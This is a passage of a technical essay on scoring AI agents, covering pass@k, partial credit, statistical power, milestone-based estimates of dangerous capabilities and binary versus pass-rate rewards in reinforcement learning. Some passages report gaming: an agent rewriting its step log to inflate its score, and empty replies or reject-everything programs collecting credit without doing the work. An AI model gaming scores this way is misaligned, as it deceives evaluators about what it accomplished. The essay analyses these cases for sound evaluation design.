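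In one of Walder and Karkhanis's experiments, the model Gemma2-9B solved 22% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt and 43% with sixteen. The formula would give 98% for sixteen attempts if every problem had the same 22% chance of being solved. The real gain was much smaller because some problems are harder than others, and extra attempts don't help with a problem the model never solves. Llama3.1-8B improved only from 51% to 57%.

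Some models gain more than others from extra attempts, so the number of attempts can change their ranking. GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2% of Cuadron and Gupta's chains per attempt, and Kimi K3 completed 44.2%. When the best of eight attempts counted, Kimi K3 led 68.2% to 63.9%.

Whether extra submissions inflate a score depends on whether the user can tell which ones work. With a reliable test, a user can run eight programs and keep the one that works. Without one, a score for the best of the eight overstates what the user gets. For a fair comparison, the evaluator has to set the number of attempts, but can report results for more than one value. If c of n attempts succeed, that is enough to estimate pass@k for every k up to n, with the formula 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

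### Fixed units with and without partial credit

Pass-or-fail scoring isn't the reason an end-to-end score resists unit inflation, as attempt B can show. Suppose this attempt, which fixed the clock changes but broke six ordinary tests, came with the five-step log. The agent then rewrites the log, either splitting a correct step into six or leaving out the two wrong steps.

| | Fraction of units correct | 1 if every unit is correct, otherwise 0 |
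|---|---|---|
| **Agent-chosen units** (steps in the log) | As written: 0.6. After splitting: 0.8. After leaving out: 1 | As written: 0. After splitting: 0. After leaving out: 1 |
| **Evaluator-fixed units** (hidden tests) | 0.4 in all three cases | 0 in all three cases |

Both scores based on the log can change even when the program doesn't, and the all-or-nothing score changes more, from 0 to 1. The scores based on the hidden tests stay the same. An evaluator who only wants to stop the agent from inflating its score by redividing its work can therefore keep partial credit, as long as the units are fixed and the check runs on the final result.

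A fixed list of units is not quite enough without a check on the result. One example in Anthropic's guide grades a security repair partly by a list of required actions: reading the relevant files, editing a file and running the tests. Splitting the work into smaller steps can't lengthen that list. But an agent could take all three actions without repairing anything, which is presumably why the example also includes tests of the repaired code.

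### What the all-or-nothing rule adds

With partial credit, success on easy units makes up for failure on hard ones, so the score depends on how the evaluator divides the work. Attempt A scored 0.8 by passing eight tests of ordinary bookings and failing two on clock changes. If the evaluator adds ten more tests of ordinary bookings, attempt A passes 18 of 20 and scores 0.9 for the same work. With 98 ordinary tests and the same two on clock changes, it would score 0.98.

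Weights can correct this, as equal weights for the two groups of tests did earlier, but someone has to choose them. Let the two clock-change tests have a combined weight w and the eight ordinary tests 1 − w. Attempt A scores 1 − w and attempt B scores (1 − w)/4 + w, so A ranks above B if w is less than 3/7 and below B if it is more. The right choice of w depends on how much the client values the repair compared with the bookings that B breaks, which the tests don't measure.

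The all-or-nothing rule avoids the choice of weights, because with any positive weights, an attempt gets a full score only if it passes every test. Attempt A gets 0 no matter how many easy tests the evaluator adds. But if the pass condition is too weak, an agent can still pass without doing any work. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks were deliberately impossible, and success meant leaving the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty replies passed all of these tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o.

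The evaluator's choice of tests matters more when failing one test fails the whole attempt. If each test has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct program, attempt C passes ten tests 90% of the time and twenty tests 82% of the time. Wrong rejections do occur. Cuadron and Gupta had a model rerun the most doubtful of 4,787 failed requests, and it attributed 795 of the failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. They regard these labels as indicative, and nearly every request the model re-examined was passed by some agent or attempt, so the tests were seldom impossible to satisfy.

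### Near-success, and parts with value of their own

The objection to all-or-nothing scoring is that it treats a near success like a complete failure. Min and colleagues give the example of two biographies, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and one with 10%. Both score 0 if every fact must be supported, although readers would prefer the first.

The threshold for success is also a choice, and it can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent always makes a program run 1.9 times as fast, while another makes it run three times as fast in half of its attempts and has no effect in the rest. With a threshold of 1.5, the first agent scores 100% and the second 50%. With a threshold of 2, the first scores 0% and the second still scores 50%. Pass-or-fail scoring therefore avoids having to choose weights, but it requires choosing a threshold whenever results come in degrees.

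Evaluators sometimes set the wrong threshold for passing. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave it a less restrictive program to work in. Some of METR's tasks told agents to reach a stated score but passed only those that exceeded it, so agents that matched the score exactly failed despite following the instructions.

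Defenders of the rule can reply that some work has value only when it is complete. The client who asked for the booking repair gains nothing from a correct diagnosis if bookings still fail when the clocks change. METR supports binary scoring on the related ground that effort can bring no return until the task is done. It also notes that raising an agent's reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%, because an agent that always succeeds needs no supervision, while one that succeeds 45% of the time needs about as much as it did at 40%.

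That reply fails when the parts are useful separately. Suppose an agent has to answer twenty unrelated customer emails, and each answer can be checked reliably. If it gets nineteen right, nineteen customers have what they needed, so a score of 0 describes the result badly. The fraction, 0.95, describes it well and is no easier to inflate, because the customers determined the number of emails. Benchmarks already work this way. An evaluator with 500 tasks applies a pass-or-fail check to each and reports the fraction passed, rather than giving no credit unless all 500 pass. The disagreement is about how much work should count as one task. If one of the twenty emails is a legal notice and the rest are routine, the fraction again lets the easy ones make up for the hard one, and the evaluator has to choose weights again.

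The chains of coding requests fall between the booking repair and the emails. Each request is for a change that the project's developers wanted, so completing it has some value alone, but later requests build on it. The ten agents completed 66 to 84% of the requests and 39 to 67% of the chains. They completed the next request 91 to 97% of the time when no earlier request was still failing, but 61 to 83% of the time when three or more were. Part of this drop occurs because failures cluster around harder requests. But the same requests also failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agents started from the developers' code.

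For such work, a score of 0 for a chain with one broken feature is too harsh, but the fraction of requests completed is too generous because it credits each request when the agent submits it. In 23 to 43% of attempts, work on a later request broke a test that had passed, so some credited features no longer worked by the end. To give partial credit, an evaluator can run the tests for all twenty requests on the final code and report the share of requests whose features still work. The agent cannot change the number of requests, and it gets no credit for a feature that it built and then broke.

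## What a binary score costs in statistical power

When an evaluator runs two agents a limited number of times, part of the gap between their scores is due to luck. Statistical power is the probability that an evaluation detects a real difference of a given size. A binary score usually has less power than a graded score from the same attempts, so an evaluator who records only passes and fails must either run more attempts or miss more real differences.

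### What a cut-off throws away

Dichotomising a graded measurement means turning it into two values at a cut-off. Medical researchers often do this, for example by counting a dieter as a success if he loses at least 5% of his weight. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, object that it makes people just either side of the cut-off look very different and hides large differences between people on the same side. The all-or-nothing rule for the ten booking tests has the same effects.

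According to Altman and Royston, splitting a measurement at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding about a third of the data. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a normally distributed measurement. The two-valued version has a correlation of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with the original, so it accounts for about 64% of the original's variance. Making up the loss takes π/2, or about 1.57, times as many observations.

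The median is a favourable place to cut. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, calculated how many subjects a trial needs for 90% power when two groups have normally distributed results and their means differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. Comparing the means takes 526 subjects per group. Comparing success rates takes more, and the number depends on where the cut-off lies:

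| Cut-off | Success rates | Subjects per group | Multiple of 526 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the two means | 54.0% and 46.0% | 827 | 1.6 |
| One standard deviation higher | 18.4% and 13.6% | 1,204 | 2.3 |
| Two standard deviations higher | 2.9% and 1.8% | 4,053 | 7.7 |

A rule that every test must pass puts the cut-off at the top of the scale, so on hard tasks the loss of power may be close to that in the last row. The exact multiples don't apply, because pass rates are rarely bell-shaped. If a suite either fails to compile or passes completely on nearly every attempt, almost all scores are 0 or 1 anyway, and the cut-off loses almost no information. Coarse partial credit can also help. Altman and Royston note that the loss of information can be quite small with four or five groups.

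Binary scores sometimes have more power than finer-grained ones. In the simulations of *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (2025), they mostly had much less, but a binary score did best when the treatment mainly changed the chance of the worst outcome and the cut-off isolated that outcome. A similar case would be a new agent that differs from its predecessor only by turning near misses into passes. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* describes another exception, in a scale that rates how well patients respond to lithium. When raters agree at one end of the scale but not at the other, splitting the scale near one end keeps more power than using every value. Partial credit could have the same weakness if graders agree about complete successes but disagree about everything below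 them.

### How many attempts a comparison takes

If an agent succeeds with probability p, its binary score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). This is the largest variance that a score between 0 and 1 can have with that mean. For any such score x, x² is at most x, so the mean of x² is at most p. The variance is the mean of x² minus p², so it is at most p − p², which equals p(1 − p). Partial credit replaces some of the zeros and ones with values in between, which reduces the variance for a given mean.

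To compare two agents, an evaluator needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / δ²

attempts from each, where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of their scores and δ is the difference between their means. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of reporting a difference between equal agents and to 80% power.

Suppose agent P succeeds in 5% of its attempts and agent Q in 10%. The variances are 0.0475 and 0.09 and the difference is 0.05, so each agent needs about 430 attempts. With 100 attempts each, the evaluation would have only about 27% power, so it would usually fail to detect a difference even though Q succeeds twice as often as P. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 attempts per agent. Telling 50% from 55%, which is also a difference of 0.05, takes about 1,560 because the variance of a binary score is greatest at 50%.

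Now suppose P's mean partial score is 0.40 and Q's is 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for both. The same formula gives about 153 attempts per agent, a little over a third as many.

The reduction in attempts depends on the gap between the scores as well as on the lower variance. If the partial scores differed by less than about 0.048, comparing them would take more attempts than comparing the binary scores.

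### Why ten tests are not ten observations

An evaluator who runs ten tests on each of 153 attempts gets 1,530 test results. Results from the same attempt tend to be correlated, as the six failures in attempt B were, so they are not 1,530 independent observations.

If m units have the same variance and any two units from one attempt have correlation ρ, they carry as much information about the mean as

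m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent units. For ten units and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding tests barely helps, since the figure never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 2.

An evaluator who ignores the correlation will understate the uncertainty. With ten tests per attempt and a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is 2.3 times the one calculated from independent results. An evaluator using a significance test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate would then find a difference between two equally good agents about 40% of the time. The simplest protection is to calculate one score per attempt and measure how much those scores vary. The standard deviation of 0.25 in the example measures variation between per-attempt scores, so it already includes the effect of correlation.

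The correlation also determines how much partial credit saves. If every test has the same chance of passing, telling 0.40 from 0.48 takes the following numbers of attempts:

| Correlation between tests of one attempt | Independent tests that ten are worth | Attempts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 330 |
| 1 | 1 | 600 |

The figure of 153 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. At a correlation of 0.5, most of the advantage over the 430 attempts required for the binary comparison disappears.

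### Estimating rare successes from milestones

When successes are very rare, an evaluator may see none. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had this problem in 2024 when they tested whether models could carry out dangerous multi-step tasks, such as acquiring resources for themselves. They divided each task into ordered milestones. When no complete run succeeded, they started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone, measured how often it reached the next one, and multiplied the rates to estimate the chance of completing the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to multilevel splitting, a technique from the 1950s for estimating the probability of rare events.

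One of the tasks, implementing a research paper, had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone, and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. Forty failed runs of the complete task would have lowered the upper bound only to about 9% at the same 97.5% level.

To see where the precision comes from, suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each with probability 1/20, so it completes the task 1 time in 400. An evaluator who runs the full task 100 times has a 78% chance of seeing no success. About 95 of the runs end at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. If the evaluator instead runs each milestone 100 times, at roughly the same total cost, each pass rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. In a simulation, the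 variance of the product of the two rates was 9.5 times lower than that of the end-to-end estimate. Adding milestones reduces the variance further, but eight are nearly as good as sixteen.

Later in 2024, researchers re-examined the method on ten agent tasks involving terminal commands, short programs and puzzles. Each task had between two and five milestones, and the researchers ran each milestone and each full task 100 times, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the method's intervals contained the measured success rate on nine of the ten tasks. When they counted only the final output, the measured rate was above the interval on seven. Two of those seven misses were by less than 2 percentage points, which chance could explain with 100 runs, but several were large. On a task about quantities of freon, for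 example, the method estimated a success rate of 56%, with an upper limit of 65%, but the agent produced the right final answer 91% of the time.

The reason is that the product only counts success by the planned route:

P(success) = P(success through every milestone) + P(success by another route)

The agents did not always follow the expected milestones. They could sometimes guess a result that an earlier milestone was supposed to supply. On one problem, the designers expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. An agent might also complete a milestone without submitting the result in the form the grader expected. The evaluators fixed the list in advance, so the agents could not inflate the number of milestones, but the list still did not describe well how agents solve the tasks.

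The estimate also depends on the starting states. On one two-part task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. Starting the second part from those solutions gave an estimated success rate of 0.1% for the whole task, while starting from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. The measured rate was 1%.

Multiplying milestone success rates can also give the wrong answer when the milestones share a cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of an agent that either passes both milestones or fails both, depending on one hidden condition. If the condition holds with probability 1/20, each milestone tested separately has a success rate of 1/20 and the product is 1/400, but the agent completes the whole task 1 time in 20. In an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, underestimating the success rate by a factor of twenty is a much worse mistake than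 reporting a wide interval.

They also reanalysed the forty failures to see how many tries an agent could have before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone separately. The limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed. Both figures assume that the prepared states represent what the agent would encounter on its own, which the test runs don't check.

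### Fewer trials for robots

The practical case for partial credit is stronger in robotics, because trials on physical machines are slow and a comparison often uses only 10 to 60 of them. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) used recorded trials from an earlier study to compare partial credit with binary success. In each comparison, one policy (a trained program that controls a robot) had trained on many tasks before specialising in the task at hand, and the other had trained on that task alone. The comparisons covered five tasks on real hardware, with 50 trials per policy, and five in simulation, with 200. Partial credit was the share of subtasks completed, with six to eight equally weighted outcomes that the evaluators had fixed beforehand.

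Their test examines the results after every pair of trials and stops once the evidence is strong enough. A running total X starts at 1, and each pair multiplies it:

X → X × (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old))

Here r_new and r_old are the two policies' scores, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the test adjusts using earlier results. If X reaches 20, the evaluator concludes that the new policy is better, with at most a 5% chance of reaching that conclusion if it isn't better. X doesn't change under binary scoring when both policies fail or both succeed, whereas two failures that score 0.7 and 0.3 under partial credit still add evidence.

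Using partial credit, this test needed 598 of the 2,000 simulated trials, while the most efficient binary test needed 1,280. On hardware, it needed 286 of 500 trials, while the binary test needed 376. Snyder and colleagues reported that, across the methods they tried, partial credit reduced the number of trials needed by 50 to 60% in simulation and 24 to 30% on hardware.

On four of the five simulated tasks, tests using either kind of score reached a conclusion, and partial credit needed at most a quarter as many trials as binary scoring. On the fifth, neither test reached a conclusion, so both used all 400 trials. On hardware, tests reached a conclusion on four tasks with partial credit but only two with binary scoring.

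These results depend on trials being independent and on subtask results being informative about the policy's quality. The partial-credit test establishes that one policy makes more progress on average, whereas the binary test establishes that it succeeds more often.

### Continuous scores for small models

Developers of language models have a similar difficulty when they use small models to choose training data for a large one. The small models may fail nearly every problem, so their accuracy gives little basis for a choice. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured a benchmark's signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, and its noise as the variation in one model's score across the last versions saved during its training. They divided both by the average score to make benchmarks with different scales comparable.

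They then replaced the usual scores, such as accuracy, with bits-per-byte. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. It changes whenever that probability changes, even if the model would still answer wrongly. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, which contains short programming problems.

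Developers' choices between training datasets also became more reliable. Heineman and colleagues checked how often two small models trained on different datasets ranked in the same order as two larger models trained on the same two datasets. Agreement rose from 46%, about chance, to 77% on GSM8K, and improved on 90% of the benchmarks. Errors in predicting a much larger model's score from smaller ones fell on 73.3% of the benchmarks but rose on others, from 7.6% to 27.8% on the reading test SQuAD and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy questions.

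This is good evidence that a continuous score can reveal differences that a binary one hides, but weaker evidence for partial credit in agent evaluations. Bits-per-byte depends on the probability the model assigns to a reference answer, and a model can write a correct program that looks nothing like the reference. The ranking check also uses bits-per-byte for both the small and large models, so a better result shows that the small model's score predicts the large model's score. It doesn't directly show that the small model's score predicts how many problems the large model will solve.

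### When partial scores point the other way

The extra power from partial credit helps detect a difference in something other than the success rate. If the client only cares whether the work is finished, a precise comparison of partial scores may not help and can mislead.

Agents P and Q can show how. P succeeded in 5% of its attempts and Q in 10%. This time, suppose P has the mean partial score of 0.48 and Q the 0.40. That is quite possible. P's failed attempts would average about 0.45 and Q's about 0.33:

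| | Success rate | Mean score of failed attempts | Mean score of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5% | 0.453 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.453 = 0.48 |
| Q | 10% | 0.333 | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.333 = 0.40 |

With 153 attempts per agent, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting P's lead in partial credit. But a client who needs finished repairs should still choose Q, which completes repairs twice as often. Running more attempts would make an evaluator who relies on partial credit more confident in choosing P, which is the wrong agent for that client.

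Snapinn and Jiang describe a related case from medicine, in which two treatments have the same mean result but one has more successes because its results vary more. Some patients seem to benefit from that treatment and others seem to be harmed by it.

It is hard to say how often agents' scores conflict in this way. The two models that AixBench ranked in opposite orders were too close for the order to mean much. If their measured success rates were the true rates, detecting the difference would take around 4,800 tasks per model.

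There is no conflict when the client wants the parts themselves, as with the twenty customer emails. Otherwise, the evaluator needs some evidence that agents with higher partial scores also succeed more often. Some benchmarks report checkpoint scores alongside full success, which at least lets readers see whether the two agree.

### Getting power back with a binary score

Running the same tasks more times reduces noise only up to a point if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about tasks in general. Suppose an agent solves half of a benchmark's tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. With one run per task, the variance of a task's score is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from differences between tasks and 0.09 from chance within each task. Eight runs per task reduce the second part to about 0.01 but leave the first unchanged, so the total falls only to 0.17. Using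 eight times as many different tasks, with one run each, would reduce the variance of the average score to an eighth. Neither more runs nor more tasks can correct for a check that passes wrong programs, because false passes don't average out.

Pairing, or comparing two agents on the same tasks, removes much of the variation between tasks. A task that is hard for both agents lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. With binary scores and one run each, only tasks that exactly one agent solves contribute to the difference. Suppose P solves 5% of tasks, Q solves 10%, and Q solves four-fifths of the tasks that P does. Then P alone solves 1% of tasks and Q alone solves 6%, and the evaluator needs about 210 attempts per agent instead of the 430 needed without pairing. If the agents' successes were unrelated, pairing would save nothing.

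Pairing also helps with graded scores, provided the evaluator records how large each difference is. According to *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, a paired test that records only which side did better needs about 1.57 times as many observations as one that uses the size of each difference, at least when the differences are normally distributed.

The evaluator can also stop as soon as the answer is clear. In the robot comparisons, the best sequential test with binary scores used 25% fewer hardware trials and 36% fewer simulated ones than the full allotment. Stopping early requires a test designed for repeated checking, because an evaluator who applies an ordinary test after every trial and stops at the first favourable result will report far too many false differences.

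If both agents nearly always fail, adding easier tasks can help more than adding attempts. Suppose Q's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are about 2.1 times P's on every task, the ratio implied by success rates of 10% and 5%. On tasks that P solves 40% of the time, Q would then succeed 58% of the time, and about 110 attempts per agent would be enough to detect the difference. Tasks can also be too easy. If P solved 95%, Q would solve about 98%, and the evaluator would need around 850 attempts per agent.

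Using easier tasks brings back a version of the earlier problem, because the agent that does better on them may not do better on hard ones. Adding more tasks does not always help either. Heineman and colleagues found a higher signal-to-noise ratio on 16 subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, than on the whole test.

*Analysis of responder-based endpoints* (Wason, McMenamin and Dodd, 2020) describes the augmented binary method, a technique from medical statistics that uses graded results without changing what counts as success. It fits a statistical model to the graded measurements and uses the model to estimate the proportion of patients above the cut-off. A patient just below the cut-off therefore contributes more to the estimate than one far below it. The average gain in simulations was equivalent to adding at least 30% more patients, and the gain in a reanalysis of a rheumatoid arthritis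 trial was equivalent to adding more than 50%.

For agents, this method would still estimate the success rate but would also use information from near misses. It assumes that the graded measurements are normally distributed or can be transformed to be. Pass rates that pile up at 0 and 1 don't fit that assumption, so an evaluator would need a different model and would need to check its estimates against ordinary success counts.

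## What a binary reward costs when most attempts fail

An evaluator can still learn something from failed attempts. For example, a hundred failures in a row suggest that an agent's success rate is below about 3%. But in training with a binary reward, a group of attempts that all fail usually leaves the model unchanged, however much compute they used.

### Groups that change nothing

In GRPO, each attempt's advantage multiplies the change that would make that attempt more probable. Leaving out refinements, the update from one group is

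update = η · Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x)

π(y_i | x) is the probability that the model produces attempt y_i for task x, ∇ gives the direction in which moving the model's parameters raises that probability, and η is a small step size. When all sixteen attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and so is the sum. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 therefore doesn't help.

A single success is enough to produce an update. In a group with one success and fifteen failures, the success gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26.

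If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group, one with at least one success and one failure, is

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

The remaining groups are uninformative:

| Success rate | Uninformative groups, 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
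| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically none |

An average success rate can hide the problem, because tasks differ in difficulty. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition mathematics problems, and it failed every attempt on 147 of them. They then trained it on the whole set with GRPO and a binary reward. After 1,200 steps, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than 75% of the 147 problems.

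Agents on long tasks can also receive no reward because they never finish. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding agent trained with a binary reward. Early in training, it sometimes kept writing and revising tests without submitting a patch. It got no credit for its progress, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. The developers then forced the agent to submit its work and adjusted the reward according to why each attempt had ended.

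With partial credit, a group of failed programs can still produce an update, because a program that passes 70% of its tests gets a different advantage from one that passes 30%. It is less clear whether that update helps.

### Puzzles the model had never solved

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DELTA, partly to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve at all before. Some of its problems adapt Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in it. In the HAS family of problems, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

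The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts. The researchers trained it on 742 of them, with 48 problems per step and sixteen attempts at each, and compared three rewards:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Binary throughout | Training stalled |
| Pass rate throughout | Early progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
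| Pass rate for about 100 steps, then binary | The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100% |

A plausible explanation is that the warm-up made successes just common enough for training on the binary reward to work. Each step used 768 attempts, which gives about one success every thirteen steps at a 0.01% success rate and nearly eight per step at 1%. Each rare success then gets a large advantage.

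Continuing to reward the pass rate didn't have this effect. A program that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is the right answer, so it gets partial credit without detecting the pattern. The same program gets no credit under the binary reward.

On the sixteen processors that Sun and colleagues used, 1,000 steps took about three days, so the long plateau, 450 steps with little visible progress, would take about 32 hours. A developer watching only the success rate might well have stopped the run. Saving successful attempts and reusing up to three of them in later groups for the same problem made the success rate jump sooner, but the model then improved more slowly.

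The same plateau and sudden rise appeared with a larger model, Nemotron-14B, and on a second Manufactoria family. On a harder family called PREPEND, however, training on the pass rate raised it only a little before it levelled off, and no program ever passed all its tests.

### Ordinary programming problems

Li and colleagues tested the same idea on a more conventional collection of programming problems. They trained three models on 3,521 problems for 768 steps, with sixteen attempts per problem, and changed only the reward. All three models used GRPO. For one of them, they repeated the comparison with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. These are the results on 403 new problems:

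| Model and algorithm | One attempt: binary reward | One attempt: pass-rate reward | Sixteen attempts: binary reward | Sixteen attempts: pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

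With one attempt, the two rewards performed about equally except on Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward did better. With sixteen attempts, the binary reward led in all four comparisons, but by only about two percentage points. In the first row, the model trained on the binary reward solved 15 test problems that the other model didn't, and the other model solved 8 that it didn't. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a fifth of the time. The four comparisons also used the same test problems, so they aren't independent. These results give no reason to expect the pass rate to improve final performance, but they are weaker evidence that it does harm.

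The pass-rate reward sped up early learning for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B under GRPO, but the binary reward later caught up. The early lead was smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies differences between partly correct programs when complete successes are rare.

The extra signal didn't help the model solve many new problems either. The two GRPO runs with this model had the same outcome, solved or unsolved, on 97% of the training problems, and 774 problems went unsolved in both. Giving harder tests more weight produced success rates of 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with sixteen. A two-stage run, with 256 steps of pass-rate reward followed by 512 of binary reward, produced 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as binary reward alone.

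### Why more passed tests can lead the wrong way

Li and colleagues found that the pass rate was not effectively a binary reward, as it would be if the tests for a problem nearly always passed or failed together. Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards, and 47.2% of the attempts scored strictly between 0 and 1. Since the pass rate gave plenty of signal, they then examined the direction of that signal.

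They took 392 problems from an early stage of training on which all sixteen attempts had failed, but for which a stronger model could write a correct program. For each problem, they applied one small update based on the pass rates and measured

Δ = log π_after(correct program) − log π_before(correct program)

A positive Δ means the update made the correct program more probable. The values clustered around zero because some failed attempts pushed the model towards the correct program and others pushed it away, so their effects largely cancelled. Adding a reworded version of the correct program to the group made Δ clearly positive with either reward.

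This test is somewhat indirect. It measures one update at one stage of training, and an update could bring the model closer to a different correct program without making the reference program more probable.

The brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests on the grid problem shows how partial credit can push a model in the wrong direction. The program multiplied all the numbers together and then divided by each in turn. A fast solution has to keep the numbers small by reducing them modulo 12345, but ordinary division no longer works on the reduced numbers. The program needed a different method rather than a small correction.

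To see how often pass rates favoured such programs, the researchers asked a language model to compare each failed program with the correct one. They called a failure helpful if it was close to the correct program and a small fix might repair it, and harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a shortcut or was too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had failures of both kinds. On 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful attempt passed more tests than the best helpful one. On 225 of all 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful attempt had a positive advantage while at least one helpful attempt had a negative one, so training would reinforce the harmful attempt and discourage the helpful one.

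The 36.5% figure is fairly robust. It ranged from 28.8% to 37.4% when Li and colleagues changed the judging instructions and tried a second judge. The 57.4% figure is the highest in a range that goes down to 21.5%. It fell to 41.9% when the same judge could no longer see each program's pass rate, which suggests that the pass rates had influenced the verdicts. "Harmful" is also judged relative to one correct program, and a different algorithm may still lead to a correct one.

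The evaluators set the tests in both studies, so neither involved unit inflation. Partial credit still misled training, because the number of tests a program passes is a poor measure of how much work remains.

### Why the two studies may differ

Neither study tried its rewards on the other's problems, so part of the explanation has to be conjecture.

The starting success rate has the best support. In another part of DELTA, models write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct could already solve some of the easiest problems. When Sun and colleagues trained it on these problems with only the binary reward, its success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200, so a warm-up is not always necessary once a few attempts succeed. They also report that a 100-step warm-up made training faster and steadier when the starting success rate was low but above zero, which fits the faster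 early learning that Li and colleagues saw with GRPO.

The starting rate is probably not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues' collection contained many problems their models never solved, and the pass rate made almost no difference on those either.

The kind of problem may also matter. The HAS problems share one underlying strategy, so a success on any of them can help with the rest. The other collection required many different algorithms, and each of its problems came up only about 14 times during training, whereas each HAS problem came up about 36 times before the sudden rise. Sun and colleagues warn that large mixed collections dilute the signal from their hardest problems in this way. The failure on PREPEND shows that the family of problems matters even with the same model and programming language, but neither study compared a single family with a mixed collection under the same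 rewards.

The timing of the switch is a weaker explanation. Sun and colleagues switched to the binary reward after about 100 steps and Li and colleagues after 256, but Li and colleagues' run still had 512 steps left, longer than the plateau on HAS. Neither study tried several switching points. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) tried several for a different kind of warm-up, and the best one depended on the tasks. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, extending the warm-up from 20 to 40 of 100 steps raised the success rate from 88.3% to 94.9%. On new tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, extending it from 40 to 60 steps lowered the success rate from 36.6% to 32.2%.

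### Keeping a binary reward informative

Developers can also keep the binary reward and change which attempts it applies to, most simply by selecting tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training a coding agent after removing every task it always solved and a random 90% of those it never solved. This saves computing but discards most of the tasks just beyond the agent's ability.

The selection can also go out of date, because difficulty depends on the model and on how long its responses can be. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that raising one model's response limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. Many of the original failures were therefore responses that hit the limit.

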